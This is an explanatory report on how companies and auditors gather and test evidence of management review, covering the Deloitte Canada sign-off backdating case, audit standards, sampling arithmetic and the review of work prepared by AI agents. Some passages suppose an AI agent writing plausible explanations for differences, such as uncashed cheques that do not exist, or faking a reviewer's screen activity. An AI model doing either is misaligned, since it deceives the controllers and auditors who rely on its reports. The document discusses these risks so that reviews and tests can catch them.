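Staff in the firm's national office had seen the risk of backdating and considered telling auditors not to do it. They decided against a warning because they thought the firm could neither prevent nor detect the practice, according to the *Order* (2021) of the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), an audit regulator. CPA Ontario adds that the staff feared a warning would spread the idea. The backdating stopped after an auditor raised a concern in February 2018 and the firm blocked changes to the clocks.

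The regulators give different totals because they covered different audits. The PCAOB found backdating in at least six audits and two quarterly reviews under its standards, according to its order as quoted by Compliance Week. CPAB found it in work for 29 public-company clients, and CPA Ontario counted 930 instances in at least 39 audits of public and private entities. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied CPAB's allegations, but it had itself reported the conduct.

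The backdating often began with a quality check. Auditors ran a program that looked for missing sign-offs and for reviewers who had signed before preparers, and then told colleagues to fill the gaps with backdated sign-offs. Some also deleted and replaced sign-offs to put them in the right order, according to the PCAOB passages in Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*. The files then passed the check, but they no longer showed when anyone had done or reviewed the work. A company that tests only whether its sign-offs are complete and in sequence tempts its staff to do the same.

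The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Kabani & Company, Inc* (2017) describes a more serious case, in which a Los Angeles audit firm altered its files before a PCAOB inspection. In one file, all 372 work papers were signed off as completed by staff and reviewed by partners on the same day. In another, the sign-offs were dated 10 June, but some of the letters under review arrived between 16 and 20 June. Investigators also found documents whose last-modified times were earlier than their creation times, because someone had set back a computer's clock. A former colleague had given investigators earlier copies of two files, which the firm could not alter, and these showed that one of those files had since grown from 158 documents to 1,104 work papers.

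A similar case followed in 2022, when the PCAOB revoked the registration of the Vancouver firm Hay & Watson. Staff there had backdated work papers months after the deadline for assembling them (Canadian Accountant, 2022).

Records can also mislead by accident. If a reviewer selects 600 entries and clicks "approve" once, the software may stamp her name on each entry as though she had reviewed it separately. She may have had a good reason to approve them together, such as having checked the total, but the record should show that she approved all 600 at once and what she checked. The software should also cancel an approval if the AI later updates the draft with new data.

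Notes written months later have a similar problem. If an auditor asks in November what the reviewer did in April, the reviewer may honestly describe what she usually does instead of what she did that time. According to the Canadian standard, documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate. CPA Ontario describes an honest way to handle a late sign-off, which is to record the actual date of the sign-off and note when the work was finished.

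A specific review comment, such as "Agreed to meter readings; change from February investigated", used to be at least weak evidence that someone had looked, because it took some effort to write. An AI assistant can now produce 600 such comments in minutes without anyone opening a worksheet. The record should show who or what drafted each comment and what the reviewer changed. Ren and colleagues would allow a readable account of an agent's decision if every statement in it cites the underlying records. For review comments, that would mean linking "agreed to meter readings" to the worksheet and the calculation.

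If five accountants share the log-in "month-end", an approval from that log-in doesn't show which of them gave it. Deloitte's Canadian software let auditors sign off on another person's behalf until the 2016 update also removed that feature. An AI agent that works through Reed's account can likewise approve entries in her name, so it needs its own account.

Logs are weaker evidence if the person whose work they record can edit them. A controller who can delete the $4,000 draft can make it look as if the AI never made the mistake. Logs can also lose evidence by accident. Khatchadourian's program rewrote the logs for cases where the agent's decisions changed between attempts, and left the tools' outputs blank. It would be safer to send the original log to a system that the finance department can read but not change, and to take timestamps from a server instead of the reviewer's computer.

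### Time and click data

Review software can also record how long an entry stays on the screen, which attachments the reviewer opens and how far she scrolls. These data are better for casting doubt on a review than for confirming one. If Reed approves an entry two seconds after opening it and never opens the worksheet, she almost certainly did not compare the entry with the worksheet then, though she may have done so earlier or on paper. If the entry stays open for four minutes, she may have checked it carefully or taken a phone call.

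Average review times can also mislead, because a sensible reviewer might spend five seconds on a $90 entry and ten minutes on a $900,000 estimate. Requiring her to spend at least 30 seconds on each entry would take time away from the estimate, and might mainly make her wait before clicking. If 300 of her 600 approvals came at 31 seconds, the company would have good reason to suspect she was just waiting.

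Once staff know which activity the company measures, they can easily produce it. They can open every attachment without reading it, leave an entry on the screen during lunch, or run a script that scrolls through documents. An AI assistant with access to the reviewer's screen could do all of this at a believable pace. A reviewer's own calculation is harder to fake because a tester can compare it with the source. Activity data are probably most useful for choosing which approvals to examine, especially if the company sets no activity targets.

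Collecting the data also involves monitoring employees. A log of every pause can reveal that someone is ill, caring for a child or slower because of a disability. A manager could rank staff or decide whom to dismiss using data that was collected to test a control. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees inside a company, have a legal say over technology that monitors staff.

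To check whether Reed opened the meter worksheet, a tester needs a record of that action, not of all her mouse movements. The company could keep such records only for important controls, tell reviewers what it collects, and give access to testers but not line managers. Removing names would protect staff better, but then the company could not use the data to show that Reed opened the worksheet.

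## How companies and auditors test a review control

Reed's full record shows that she reviewed one accrual carefully in April. To call her monthly review an effective control, the company needs to know whether the review would catch a material misstatement if she always followed the procedure, and whether she actually followed it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of ICFR at US public companies, calls the first design effectiveness and the second operating effectiveness.

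### Design, operation and four kinds of evidence

In a test of design, auditors assume that someone with the right authority and competence follows the procedure exactly, and ask what could still go wrong. If the procedure only tells Reed to check that the debit equals the credit and that the entry uses the right accounts, she can follow it perfectly and still approve $4,000 for electricity that cost $40,000. More diligence would not help, because the fault is in the procedure. In a test of operation, auditors check whether Reed followed the procedure and had the authority and competence to do it well.

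Auditors can gather evidence in four ways, which AS 2201 ranks by how much evidence each ordinarily produces. The weakest is inquiry, which here means asking Reed how she reviews an accrual. She may describe the procedure rather than what she does, and under the standard, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control works. Observation is stronger, because an auditor who sits beside Reed can see her open the meter worksheet. But Reed knows she is being watched, and one afternoon in April reveals little about the other months.

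Inspection means examining documents, such as the version Reed approved and her question about February. It can cover months when no auditor was present, but only if the company kept records. Reperformance is the strongest procedure because it gives the best chance of finding an error Reed missed. The auditor independently calculates the amount from the meter readings and the price list, then compares the result with the $40,000 Reed approved.

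The first three procedures are usually enough to test the control's design. Auditors often combine them in a walkthrough, sometimes adding reperformance. They follow one transaction from its origin to the ledger and question the staff along the way. When an AI agent drafts the accrual, the walkthrough should begin with the meter data the agent retrieves, because an auditor who begins at Reed's screen could miss anything that went wrong before the draft reached her.

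AS 2201 sets no sample sizes. The evidence auditors need depends on how likely the control is to fail and whether a failure would result in a material weakness. They need more evidence if the review calls for difficult judgments, the account has a history of errors, or the reviewer is new. They also have to test the control directly, since correct accounts alone do not show that a review works.

### Who does the testing

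Management has to reach its own conclusion about ICFR, so its SOX team or internal auditors usually test the controls first. Management can't base any part of that conclusion on the external auditor's procedures, and under AS 2201, the auditor obtains a written statement from management that it has not done so.

The standard allows external auditors to use tests by internal auditors, other company staff, or outside parties working for management or the audit committee, and to do less testing themselves. How much they can use depends on the testers' competence and objectivity and on the risk of the control. If the SOX team tested 25 of Reed's reviews in September, the external auditor might repeat five of those tests and test ten other reviews.

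If the SOX team reports to the controller, it has a reason to go easy when it tests the controller's own review. Under AS 2201, auditors should not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. Auditors also need to do more of the work themselves as the risk rises, so they can rely least on others' testing for the reviews that involve the most judgment.

### Practice Alert No. 11

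The most detailed official advice on testing review controls is the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The staff wrote it because inspectors kept finding that auditors had tested controls badly. In 46 of the 309 audits (15%) covered by a report on the 2010 inspections, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements.

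One frequent failure concerned management review controls, in which a manager typically compares recorded amounts with expected ones and investigates significant differences. According to the staff, verifying that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The staff also thought that some auditors relied too heavily on managers' reviews without considering whether those reviews addressed the actual risks.

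The alert is guidance and creates no rules. It refers throughout to Auditing Standard No. 5, which the PCAOB has since renumbered AS 2201. In late 2025 the PCAOB still listed the alert on its *Staff Guidance* page and does not appear to have withdrawn it since. An amended AS 2201 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the amendments do not change the paragraphs on testing controls.

Much of the advice on reviews concerns precision, meaning how small a misstatement the review is able to detect. The staff name six factors that affect it, illustrated here mostly with the manufacturer's costs:

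| Factor | More precise | Less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Finding misstatements | Explaining why figures changed |
| Level of aggregation | Electricity cost at each factory | Total operating costs |
| Consistency of performance | The same steps every month | Whenever the controller has time |
| Correlation to the assertion | Comparing an accrual with meter readings to test its valuation | Checking the recorded total of customer debts to test whether overdue customers will pay |
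| Predictability of expectations | Electricity at a factory with steady output | Legal costs, which depend on who sues |
| Criteria for investigation | Investigating differences above $25,000 | Investigating only differences close to materiality |

A review can do well on one factor and still be imprecise. The controller might investigate changes above $25,000 but look only at total operating costs. If electricity is $36,000 too low and freight is $34,000 too high, the total is only $2,000 too low, so neither error is investigated.

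### The four branch controllers

The PCAOB staff illustrate the test with a company that has four similar branches. Every month, each branch controller compares the branch's salaries, utilities, facilities costs, depreciation and similar expenses with last year's figures and the forecast. The controller investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer (CFO) and then discusses the results with the CFO, who decides whether the accounts need correcting. The auditor treats this as a higher-risk control because it covers several assertions for several material accounts.

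The auditor first assesses the control's design, including whether this comparison could reveal an expense that is missing, fictitious or in the wrong place, and whether last year's figures and the forecast are a sensible basis for predicting this year's. The auditor also checks whether the threshold is low enough to catch errors that would be material together, even if none is material alone. Other considerations are whether a monthly review is frequent enough and whether the CFO and branch controllers are competent, which the auditor judges partly from experience with them in earlier audits.

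To test whether the control operates effectively, the auditor selects some of the monthly reviews and obtains the information that the branch controller used. The auditor repeats the analysis, identifies and evaluates the significant differences, and compares the results with the controller's. If the auditor finds seven differences above the threshold and the controller investigated only five, the controller missed two, which the auditor could not have learned from the sign-off alone.

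The auditor then attends some of the meetings where the differences are discussed with the CFO, or reads summaries of them. The auditor inspects what the CFO saw and evaluates the discussions, conclusions and corrections. The auditor also tests the controls over the computer system, since the financial statements and forecasts in the example both come from the same one.

The staff limit this approach to expenses that tend to be routine and predictable. For more complex accounts, a comparison with a budget may be too imprecise, and the company may need several controls. For example, a complicated tax calculation might need a review by a qualified person as well as separate controls over its main components.

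Repeating the comparison can miss errors even in routine expenses. If a branch omits a rent charge that it also left out of last year's accounts and the forecast, this year's figure will agree with both. An auditor who reperforms the analysis will find no difference, just as the branch controller found none, so somebody has to look at the lease to find the missing rent.

### A controller's review of AI-prepared reconciliations

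Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent now reconciles 60 accounts every month, and the controller reviews and approves the results. For March, the agent attributes the $18,000 difference between the ledger and the bank statement to four cheques that suppliers have not cashed. The PCAOB staff alert long predates such agents, but a tester can ask the same questions about this review.

The controller needs an expectation of the right answer that does not come from the agent. For the bank account, she can expect the two balances to agree once she allows for recent payments, and the four cheques to clear in April. If the agent writes in its draft that a difference of $18,000 is normal for March, and she accepts the difference for that reason, she is relying on the agent to check its own work. A tester should therefore ask where her expectation came from.

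A threshold for investigating differences that worked when people prepared the reconciliations may be too high when an agent prepares them. Suppose a company requires the reviewer to investigate any unexplained difference above $50,000. Across 60 accounts, differences just below that could add up to almost $3 million, which would be material if the auditor has set materiality at $2.5 million. When several people prepare the reconciliations, some of their mistakes will probably cancel out, but an agent that applies one wrong rule may err in the same direction in every account.

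The word "unexplained" causes another problem, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any difference. If the agent attributes an $80,000 difference to uncashed cheques that don't exist, the difference no longer counts as unexplained, so the threshold doesn't apply. The company could fix this by applying the threshold to all differences, explained or not, and requiring the controller to check the evidence for the agent's explanation of any difference above it.

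Testing a review control includes testing whether the data the reviewer used was complete and accurate. According to Alert No. 11, inspectors found auditors who had tested a review but not the reports that the reviewer used. Some of them had not tested the queries that extracted the data. For the bank reconciliation, the tester should trace the book balance to the general ledger and the bank balance to a statement obtained from the bank, since the agent may have misread either. The tester should also compare the list of 60 reconciliations with the ledger to see whether the agent left out an account.

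If the controller sees only a list of exceptions, her review depends on the rule that defines an exception. The tester needs to examine that rule and check some items that the agent did not flag. The results will hold for other months only if the company's IT general controls work. These controls govern who can use and change the company's systems, including an AI agent's prompts, and how the company runs those systems.

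**Competence.** The controller needs the authority to reject a reconciliation and enough knowledge to tell when she should. Years of reconciling accounts by hand will help her recognise an odd balance, but may not prepare her for an agent that marks the wrong invoice as paid because two customers paid the same amount on the same day. A tester could ask her which mistakes the agent tends to make and then look for examples in the record. If she can't name any, she may be new to the system or may never have looked closely at its work.

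**Follow-up.** The tester picks differences that the controller questioned and traces each to its resolution. For example, if one of the four cheques dated from November and the controller asked about it, the tester should find out what the staff answered, what evidence they had, and whether they cancelled the cheque or corrected the ledger. If the agent caused the error, somebody should also have searched the other reconciliations for the same mistake. If the controller approved all 720 reconciliations in a year without asking any questions, the agent may have been very accurate, or the controller may not have been checking. The tester would have to reperform some of the reconciliations to find out.

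**Changes of model during the year.** Auditors give their opinion on ICFR as of year-end, but they often test controls months earlier and then "roll forward" by gathering further evidence for the remaining period. Inspectors criticised audit teams that tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked whether anything had changed.

Suppose the auditor tests the controller's reviews in August and the vendor replaces the model in October. The review procedure is the same, but the new model may make different mistakes, and the controller's experience with the old one may lead her to look in the wrong places. It seems sensible to treat the replacement as a significant change and test some reviews performed after it. If the company redesigns the review itself, AS 2201 lets the auditor test only the new version for the ICFR opinion, provided it meets the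 same objectives and has operated long enough to test. A monthly review redesigned in December will hardly have had time to operate by year-end.

Under AS 2201, auditors can use a method called benchmarking for fully automated controls. If the auditor has tested such a control before, confirms that it has not changed, and finds the general controls over the software effective, the auditor need not repeat the full test every year. A fixed program that matches payments to invoices could qualify, but the controller's review could not, because people have lapses. An AI model also seems a poor fit for benchmarking if the vendor updates it or it gives different answers to the same prompt.

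A vendor may give its customers a report by its own auditor on the controls over the service. If that report covers January to September, it contains no tests of a model the vendor introduced in October. The customer's auditor should ask what has changed since September and consider whether to test more.

### What a sample of 25 can show

A tester selects 25 of the year's 720 reviews at random. For each, the tester checks whether the controller opened the source documents, investigated every difference above the threshold and approved the reconciliation before the deadline. The tester finds no deviations, which is what auditors call failures to perform the control as prescribed.

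The controller may still have skipped a step in reviews outside the sample. If she skipped one in a share *p* of all reviews, the chance that a random sample of 25 contains no deviation is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), which is about 11.3%, or 81 of the 720 reviews. Statisticians call 11.3% the 95% upper bound on the deviation rate.

| Reviews tested | Deviations found | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate |
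|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |

When a test finds no deviations, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of the upper bound on the deviation rate, which is 12% for 25 reviews and 5% for 60. Testing 60 reviews instead of 25 cuts the bound by more than half, but the controller could still have deviated in about 35 of all the reviews performed.

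The calculation assumes that the tester draws at random from the whole year. If all 25 reviews come from April, the result applies only to April. The calculation also assumes a large number of reviews, which many controls don't have. A monthly variance analysis happens only 12 times a year. If the controller neglected it in two months and the tester picks three months at random, the tester will pick neither of the bad months about 55% of the time.

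Under AS 2201, a control can still be effective if the auditor finds a deviation, but the auditor has to consider what each deviation implies about the risk and whether to gather more evidence. The reason for the deviation matters. For example, a stand-in who skipped a step while the controller was ill is less worrying than a controller who skips it whenever the close runs late.

A deviation is different from a missed error. If the controller approves a correct reconciliation without opening the bank statement, she deviates from the procedure but misses no error. She can also follow every step and still overlook a cheque that the agent counted twice. The 11.3% therefore does not bound the share of errors she misses.

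A clean sample may provide almost no evidence of how well the controller finds errors. Suppose 4% of the AI agent's reconciliations are wrong before review. A sample of 25 will contain one wrong reconciliation on average, and about 36% of the time it will contain none. A controller who opens every document but never notices an error could pass every year if the test only checks whether she performed the review steps.

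Reperformance lets the tester see whether the approved reconciliations are right. If the tester reperforms all 25 and finds no errors, the same arithmetic puts an upper bound of 11.3% on the share of approved reconciliations that are wrong. But the reconciliations may be right because the agent made few mistakes, not because the controller caught them. Measuring her detection rate requires many reviews of items known to be wrong, which seeded errors provide. If reperformance finds an error she missed, the auditor has to work out whether she was careless or the procedure would have let anyone miss it.

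### The dispute over documentation

Testers want detailed records, and the people who have to write them think the demands have gone too far. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports on 32 interviews held between April 2018 and October 2019, 24 with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with the companies' external audit teams. The interviews focused on reviews that involve a lot of judgment.

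The accounting staff mostly supported the Sarbanes-Oxley rules and thought they had improved financial reporting, but felt that auditors wanted a record of every piece of data, discussion and thought behind a review. Each added detail prompted more questions, which required more documentation. The staff believed the documentation had reached severely diminishing returns.

The interviewees blamed PCAOB inspections more than the written standards. When inspectors criticise one audit for lack of evidence, the audit firm may demand more documents from all its clients to avoid the same criticism elsewhere. The SEC published more flexible guidance for management in 2007, but the interviewees rarely mentioned it and mostly learned what to do from their auditors. Fogarty and colleagues found that some audit files recorded which school a reviewer had attended, a detail they considered unnecessary.

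The study is limited because its eight companies volunteered, all were large enough to need an auditor's attestation, and the researchers interviewed no inspectors. Its funding came from the CAQ and from FEI's research affiliate, and both audit firms and finance managers would benefit from lighter documentation. But the accounting staff gave similar answers across companies of different sizes and industries, so their frustration was probably real. Interviews with the people who wrote the extra records can't show whether those records improved the reviews.

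Fogarty and colleagues agree with the PCAOB's staff about the value of a sign-off. They write that a reviewer's initials show that she saw a document but not how well she reviewed it. They disagree with the demand for more and more documentation as a remedy. They would rather have auditors question the people involved in an estimate and attend the meetings where managers discuss it. In the example of the four branches, the auditor also observes some meetings, or reads summaries instead.

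Observation can mislead an auditor, because managers could settle everything in an earlier meeting and then stage the review, a risk that Fogarty and colleagues acknowledge. Observation also suits a quarterly discussion of one large estimate better than 60 AI-prepared reconciliations a month, for which software can capture most of the record anyway.

Inspection results are the main argument for demanding better evidence, although the latest ones have improved sharply. PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The share with a Part I.A deficiency fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, and from 20% to 8% at the four largest US firms. A Part I.A deficiency means inspectors believe the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements, ICFR or both.

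These rates cover all serious deficiencies, not just those in testing reviews, so they are not comparable with the 15% from 2010, which covers only ICFR opinions. The PCAOB's 2026 reports on individual firms are more specific. They found Part I.A deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits at EY, 8 of 64 at KPMG and 6 of 64 at PwC. The most common deficiencies at EY were in testing the design or operation of controls, and control testing was also among the most common problems at KPMG and PwC. Reviews are only some of the controls that auditors test, so even these figures do not show how often auditors tested a review badly.

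The reason the rates fell is also unclear. Deloitte's rate fell from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000. It describes better auditing as a doubtful explanation, and changes in inspection methods or in the regulator's attitude as possible ones.

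The rates also do not describe a typical audit, because inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and only some at random, according to the PCAOB's 2026 report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that a finding does not mean the company's accounts were wrong.

An inspection finding also doesn't establish what evidence the auditor should have obtained. An auditor who accepted a signature without testing the review should have done more, but could have repeated the comparison or attended a meeting instead of asking the controller for longer notes. The inspection record therefore supports better testing more clearly than it supports longer documents.

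The PCAOB may change what it asks for. In April its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, called modernising inspections the board's top priority and said inspectors should use firms' own assessments to find risky clients and areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Audit firms can also now ask the PCAOB's staff how a standard applies, but judging by Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), that process appears to exclude questions that depend on an auditor's judgment, including whether documentation is sufficient.

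## How evidence of review affects the audit

External auditors use their tests of a review to judge the company's internal control and to decide how many of the underlying transactions to check themselves. If a controller approves AI-prepared reconciliations without looking at them, and the auditor believes the review works, the auditor may give the wrong opinion on the controls and check too few transactions.

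### What counts as enough evidence

US standards require auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence for their opinions. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explains that sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence and appropriateness its quality. Appropriate evidence must be reliable and relevant to the conclusion.

Reed's sign-off on the electricity accrual is relevant to whether she approved it, but has little bearing on whether the factory used $40,000 of electricity. The supplier's bill is good evidence of the cost, but it doesn't show what Reed did.

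The reliability of evidence depends largely on its source and how the auditor got it. A bill that the supplier sends straight to the auditor is more reliable than a copy from the company's files, which someone could have altered. The PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* warns that employees can now falsify a receipt in seconds with a free image generator. A log showing that a reviewer opened a receipt is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

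Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, the original version of today's AS 1105 on audit evidence, collecting more evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. So if Reed's sign-off on an accrual does not show that she checked it, collecting 600 such sign-offs does not show that she checked the accruals.

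### Two opinions

The auditor's opinion on the financial statements covers the figures for the whole year, while the opinion on ICFR covers the controls as of the last day of the year.

Suppose the manufacturer's books show that customers owe it $50 million. An AI agent keeps these accounts up to date and the controller reviews its work. In January the auditor finds that the agent never recorded $3 million of returned goods, so customers owe only $47 million. The company corrects the figure before publishing its accounts, so the auditor can give a clean opinion on the financial statements. But the company's own controls missed a material error. Open Exam Prep's *22.4 Control Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses*, a study guide for accountants, lists an auditor's discovery of such an error among the indicators of a material weakness. If the auditor concludes that there was one at year-end,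 the opinion on ICFR must be adverse.

The accounts can also be right simply because the AI made no serious mistakes that year, even if the controller approved everything unread.

Effective controls don't prove that the accounts are right. Open Exam Prep's *22.1 ICFR Integrated Audit Framework* lists human error, collusion and management override as limits of every system of controls. For example, a CFO could order staff to record a false sale after the controller has finished an honest review. A company that fixes a broken review in October may have effective controls on 31 December, but an error that got through in March could still be in the annual figures. When auditing those figures, the auditor can't rely on the review for the months when it was broken.

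At a company that doesn't need an opinion on ICFR, the auditor can often ignore the controller's review and test the accounts directly. That gets harder when transactions exist only as electronic records that the company's own systems created. If direct tests alone cannot provide enough evidence, US standards require the auditor to test the controls as well.

### How relying on a review reduces other testing

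Auditors connect controls and direct testing through the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement before accounting for controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too. The auditor assesses inherent and control risk, then does enough testing to bring detection risk down to the level the formula requires.

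Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If the auditor places no reliance on the controller's review, control risk is also 100%, so detection risk can be no higher than 5%. If the auditor concludes that the review and other controls would miss 30% of material misstatements, detection risk can rise to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 16.7%.

To turn these percentages into a sample size, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest acceptable error in the balance, which here is $1 million. If the $50 million that customers supposedly owe is overstated by that much, 2% of the recorded dollars are false. The auditor picks dollars at random and examines the invoice behind each one. Each pick has a 98% chance of missing the false dollars, so the probability that *n* picks all miss them is 0.98ⁿ, or about e^(−*n*/50). Setting this equal to the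 detection risk gives *n* = −50 × ln(detection risk).

| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Items to test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | about 150 |
| 70% | 7.1% | about 132 |
| 50% | 10% | about 115 |
| 30% | 16.7% | about 90 |

These sample sizes apply when the auditor expects to find no errors. Relying on the review reduces the sample of 150 items by about 60, or 40%. Each item might require the auditor to write to a customer or trace a later payment, so testing fewer items can save much more work than testing 25 reviews adds.

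The smaller sample is also more likely to miss a single large error. Auditors commonly pick dollars at even intervals, about $333,000 apart in a sample of 150 and $556,000 apart in a sample of 90. An invented invoice for $400,000 is certain to be in the larger sample, but has only a 72% chance of being in the smaller one.

US standards require auditors to do some direct testing of every significant account, however good the controls are. Sampling from recorded amounts won't find a forgotten accrual, because the accrual was never recorded. To find unrecorded liabilities, auditors check bills received and payments made after year-end.

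The percentages make the model look more scientific than it is. Many firms use labels such as "low" and "high" instead, and a control risk of 30% is a judgment about how many material misstatements would get through, not a direct measurement. The usual sample of 25 reviews mainly tests whether the controller followed the procedure. As the last section showed, even if the sample has no deviations, she could still have skipped steps in up to 11.3% of reviews. At that rate, if the reviews with skipped steps catch nothing and there are no other controls, she would have to catch about 79% of material misstatements in the remaining reviews to bring control risk down to 30%. A clean sample of sign-offs doesn't show that she catches that many.

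### If the review was weaker than the auditor thought

Suppose the auditor sets control risk at 30% and tests 90 items, but the controller was clicking "approve" on everything. The real control risk is 100%. The auditor's tests still have a 16.7% chance of missing a $1 million overstatement, and the controller's review would not have caught it, so audit risk is 16.7% instead of 5%. If the review had missed only 60% of misstatements, audit risk would be 10%.

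The calculation sets inherent risk at 100%, which assumes that the accounts contain a material misstatement. In most years they may not, so the result doesn't mean that one in six such audits ends with a wrong opinion. The risk still matters, because the auditor's job is to find a material misstatement when there is one.

If the auditor learns in January that the review was ineffective, they can raise control risk to 100% and test about 60 more items. The financial statements may still get a clean opinion, but the audit will take longer and cost more. It is worse if the auditor never finds out, which can happen because a review that catches nothing can still leave a tidy record.

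AI creates two further problems for the model. The first is that multiplying the risks works only if the auditor's tests can catch what the reviewer missed. If Reed calculates $40,000 from incorrect meter data, an auditor who repeats her calculation will also get $40,000, so the second check adds little assurance. Evidence from outside the company, such as the supplier's bill, is more useful here than rechecking the same worksheet.

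The other problem is double counting. An auditor might judge that the agent is accurate and reduce inherent risk to 50%. The auditor might then see that the controller rarely corrected anything, conclude that the process is well controlled, and set control risk at 30%. Detection risk could then rise to 33%, and the sample would fall to about 55 items. But both judgments may rest only on the lack of corrections, which is just as consistent with an inaccurate agent and an inattentive controller. An auditor who wants to lower both risks should have separate evidence for each.

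### Grading a failed review

Once the auditor knows that a review failed, the company and the auditor must each decide how serious the failure was. Suppose the controller approved reconciliations for five months without opening any evidence, and the auditor reperforms them and finds one $36,000 error. Under US standards, severity depends on how likely the control is to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be, whether or not one has occurred, so the $36,000 error alone does not determine it.

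Suppose materiality is $2.5 million. If the controller's review covered only some small accounts totalling $300,000, an overstatement of those accounts could not be material, and the failure would probably be an ordinary control deficiency. If it covered the $50 million that customers owe, an agent applying one wrong rule could easily misstate the balance by more than $2.5 million. If no other control would catch the error, the failure would probably be a material weakness. A material weakness requires only a "reasonable possibility" that a material misstatement will go uncaught, which can be well below 50%.

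A compensating control can reduce the severity of a failed review. Suppose the CFO compares customer debts with sales and cash receipts every month and investigates any difference above $1 million. This would probably reveal a material error, so the failed review might rank as a significant deficiency instead of a material weakness. Open Exam Prep's *36.3 Control Deficiency Classification Drill* stresses that a compensating control matters only if it is precise enough and there is evidence that it worked. If the CFO compares only total assets with the budget, other changes could hide a $3 million error.

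The auditor should also ask whether the compensating control depends on the same AI system that made the error. If the agent that missed the returned goods also prepares the CFO's sales report, the report will probably leave them out too, and the CFO will see no difference to investigate. A comparison with the warehouse's own count of returned goods would be a much better safeguard.

Auditors also have to consider deficiencies in combination. Suppose three managers each review a different part of the same agent's work, and none of them checks it properly. Each failure could let profit be overstated by $1 million, which is below materiality, but together they could let it be overstated by $3 million. The more a company uses one agent across its accounts, the harder it is to argue that failed reviews of that agent's work are unrelated.

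### What companies have disclosed

Companies must publish their material weaknesses, but normally don't have to publish lesser deficiencies. Investors therefore see only the most serious failures of review.

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) counted 238 companies with material weaknesses among 3,307 annual reports, or 7%. Of those companies, 84% had a weakness in the financial close or reporting, up from 71% a year earlier. They most often cited management review controls that lacked precision, timeliness or adequate oversight.

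KPMG's study identifies no material weakness caused by a failed review of AI-prepared work. It mentions AI only as background, for instance as a reason companies upgrade their accounting systems and need more technical staff. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because the study covers financial years ending no later than June 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI agents, and has no category for AI. If a controller approved an agent's work without catching its mistakes, the company could truthfully describe the weakness as an imprecise review, and investors would not learn that AI had prepared the work.

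KPMG quotes a disclosure from a company that had weak controls over software that brought in and converted data from outside payment or transaction processors. The company concluded that the manual controls relying on that data were ineffective as well. The disclosure doesn't say the software used AI, but the same reasoning would apply if a reviewer relied on an AI agent's report and the company had no good evidence that the report was right.

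### Rules for the company's AI

Both the company's AI and the auditor's AI can affect an audit. The company's AI helps produce or check the accounts, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust its output. The auditor's AI helps test those accounts, so the audit firm has to consider whether it can justify relying on it. A rule that addresses one of these questions may do little to settle the other.

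No PCAOB standard deals specifically with a client's use of AI. AS 2201 applies to an AI-supported control as it does to any other. Recent amendments to AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on responding to risks, are also relevant, although the PCAOB states that they do not address matters specific to AI. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for calendar-year companies they first apply to the 2026 audits now under way.

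The most relevant change is paragraph .10A of AS 1105. It covers information, such as a bank statement, that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor in electronic form. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the company's controls over it. *PCAOB Staff Issues Guidance on Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm King & Spalding, notes that PCAOB staff have published examples to help auditors apply the paragraph.

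Suppose the manufacturer's agent copies the closing balance from the bank statement into a spreadsheet, and the controller gives the auditor the spreadsheet. The figure began as external evidence, but the agent may have misread it. The auditor could compare it with the original statement, which takes a minute, or test the controls over the agent. Those tests have to include any relevant IT general controls, according to an article for CalCPA, California's association of accountants.

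The amendments also require a procedure used for two purposes to achieve both. An auditor who recalculates the bank reconciliation and finds it correct has evidence about the balance. To count the same work as a test of the controller's review, the auditor also needs to find out what the controller did.

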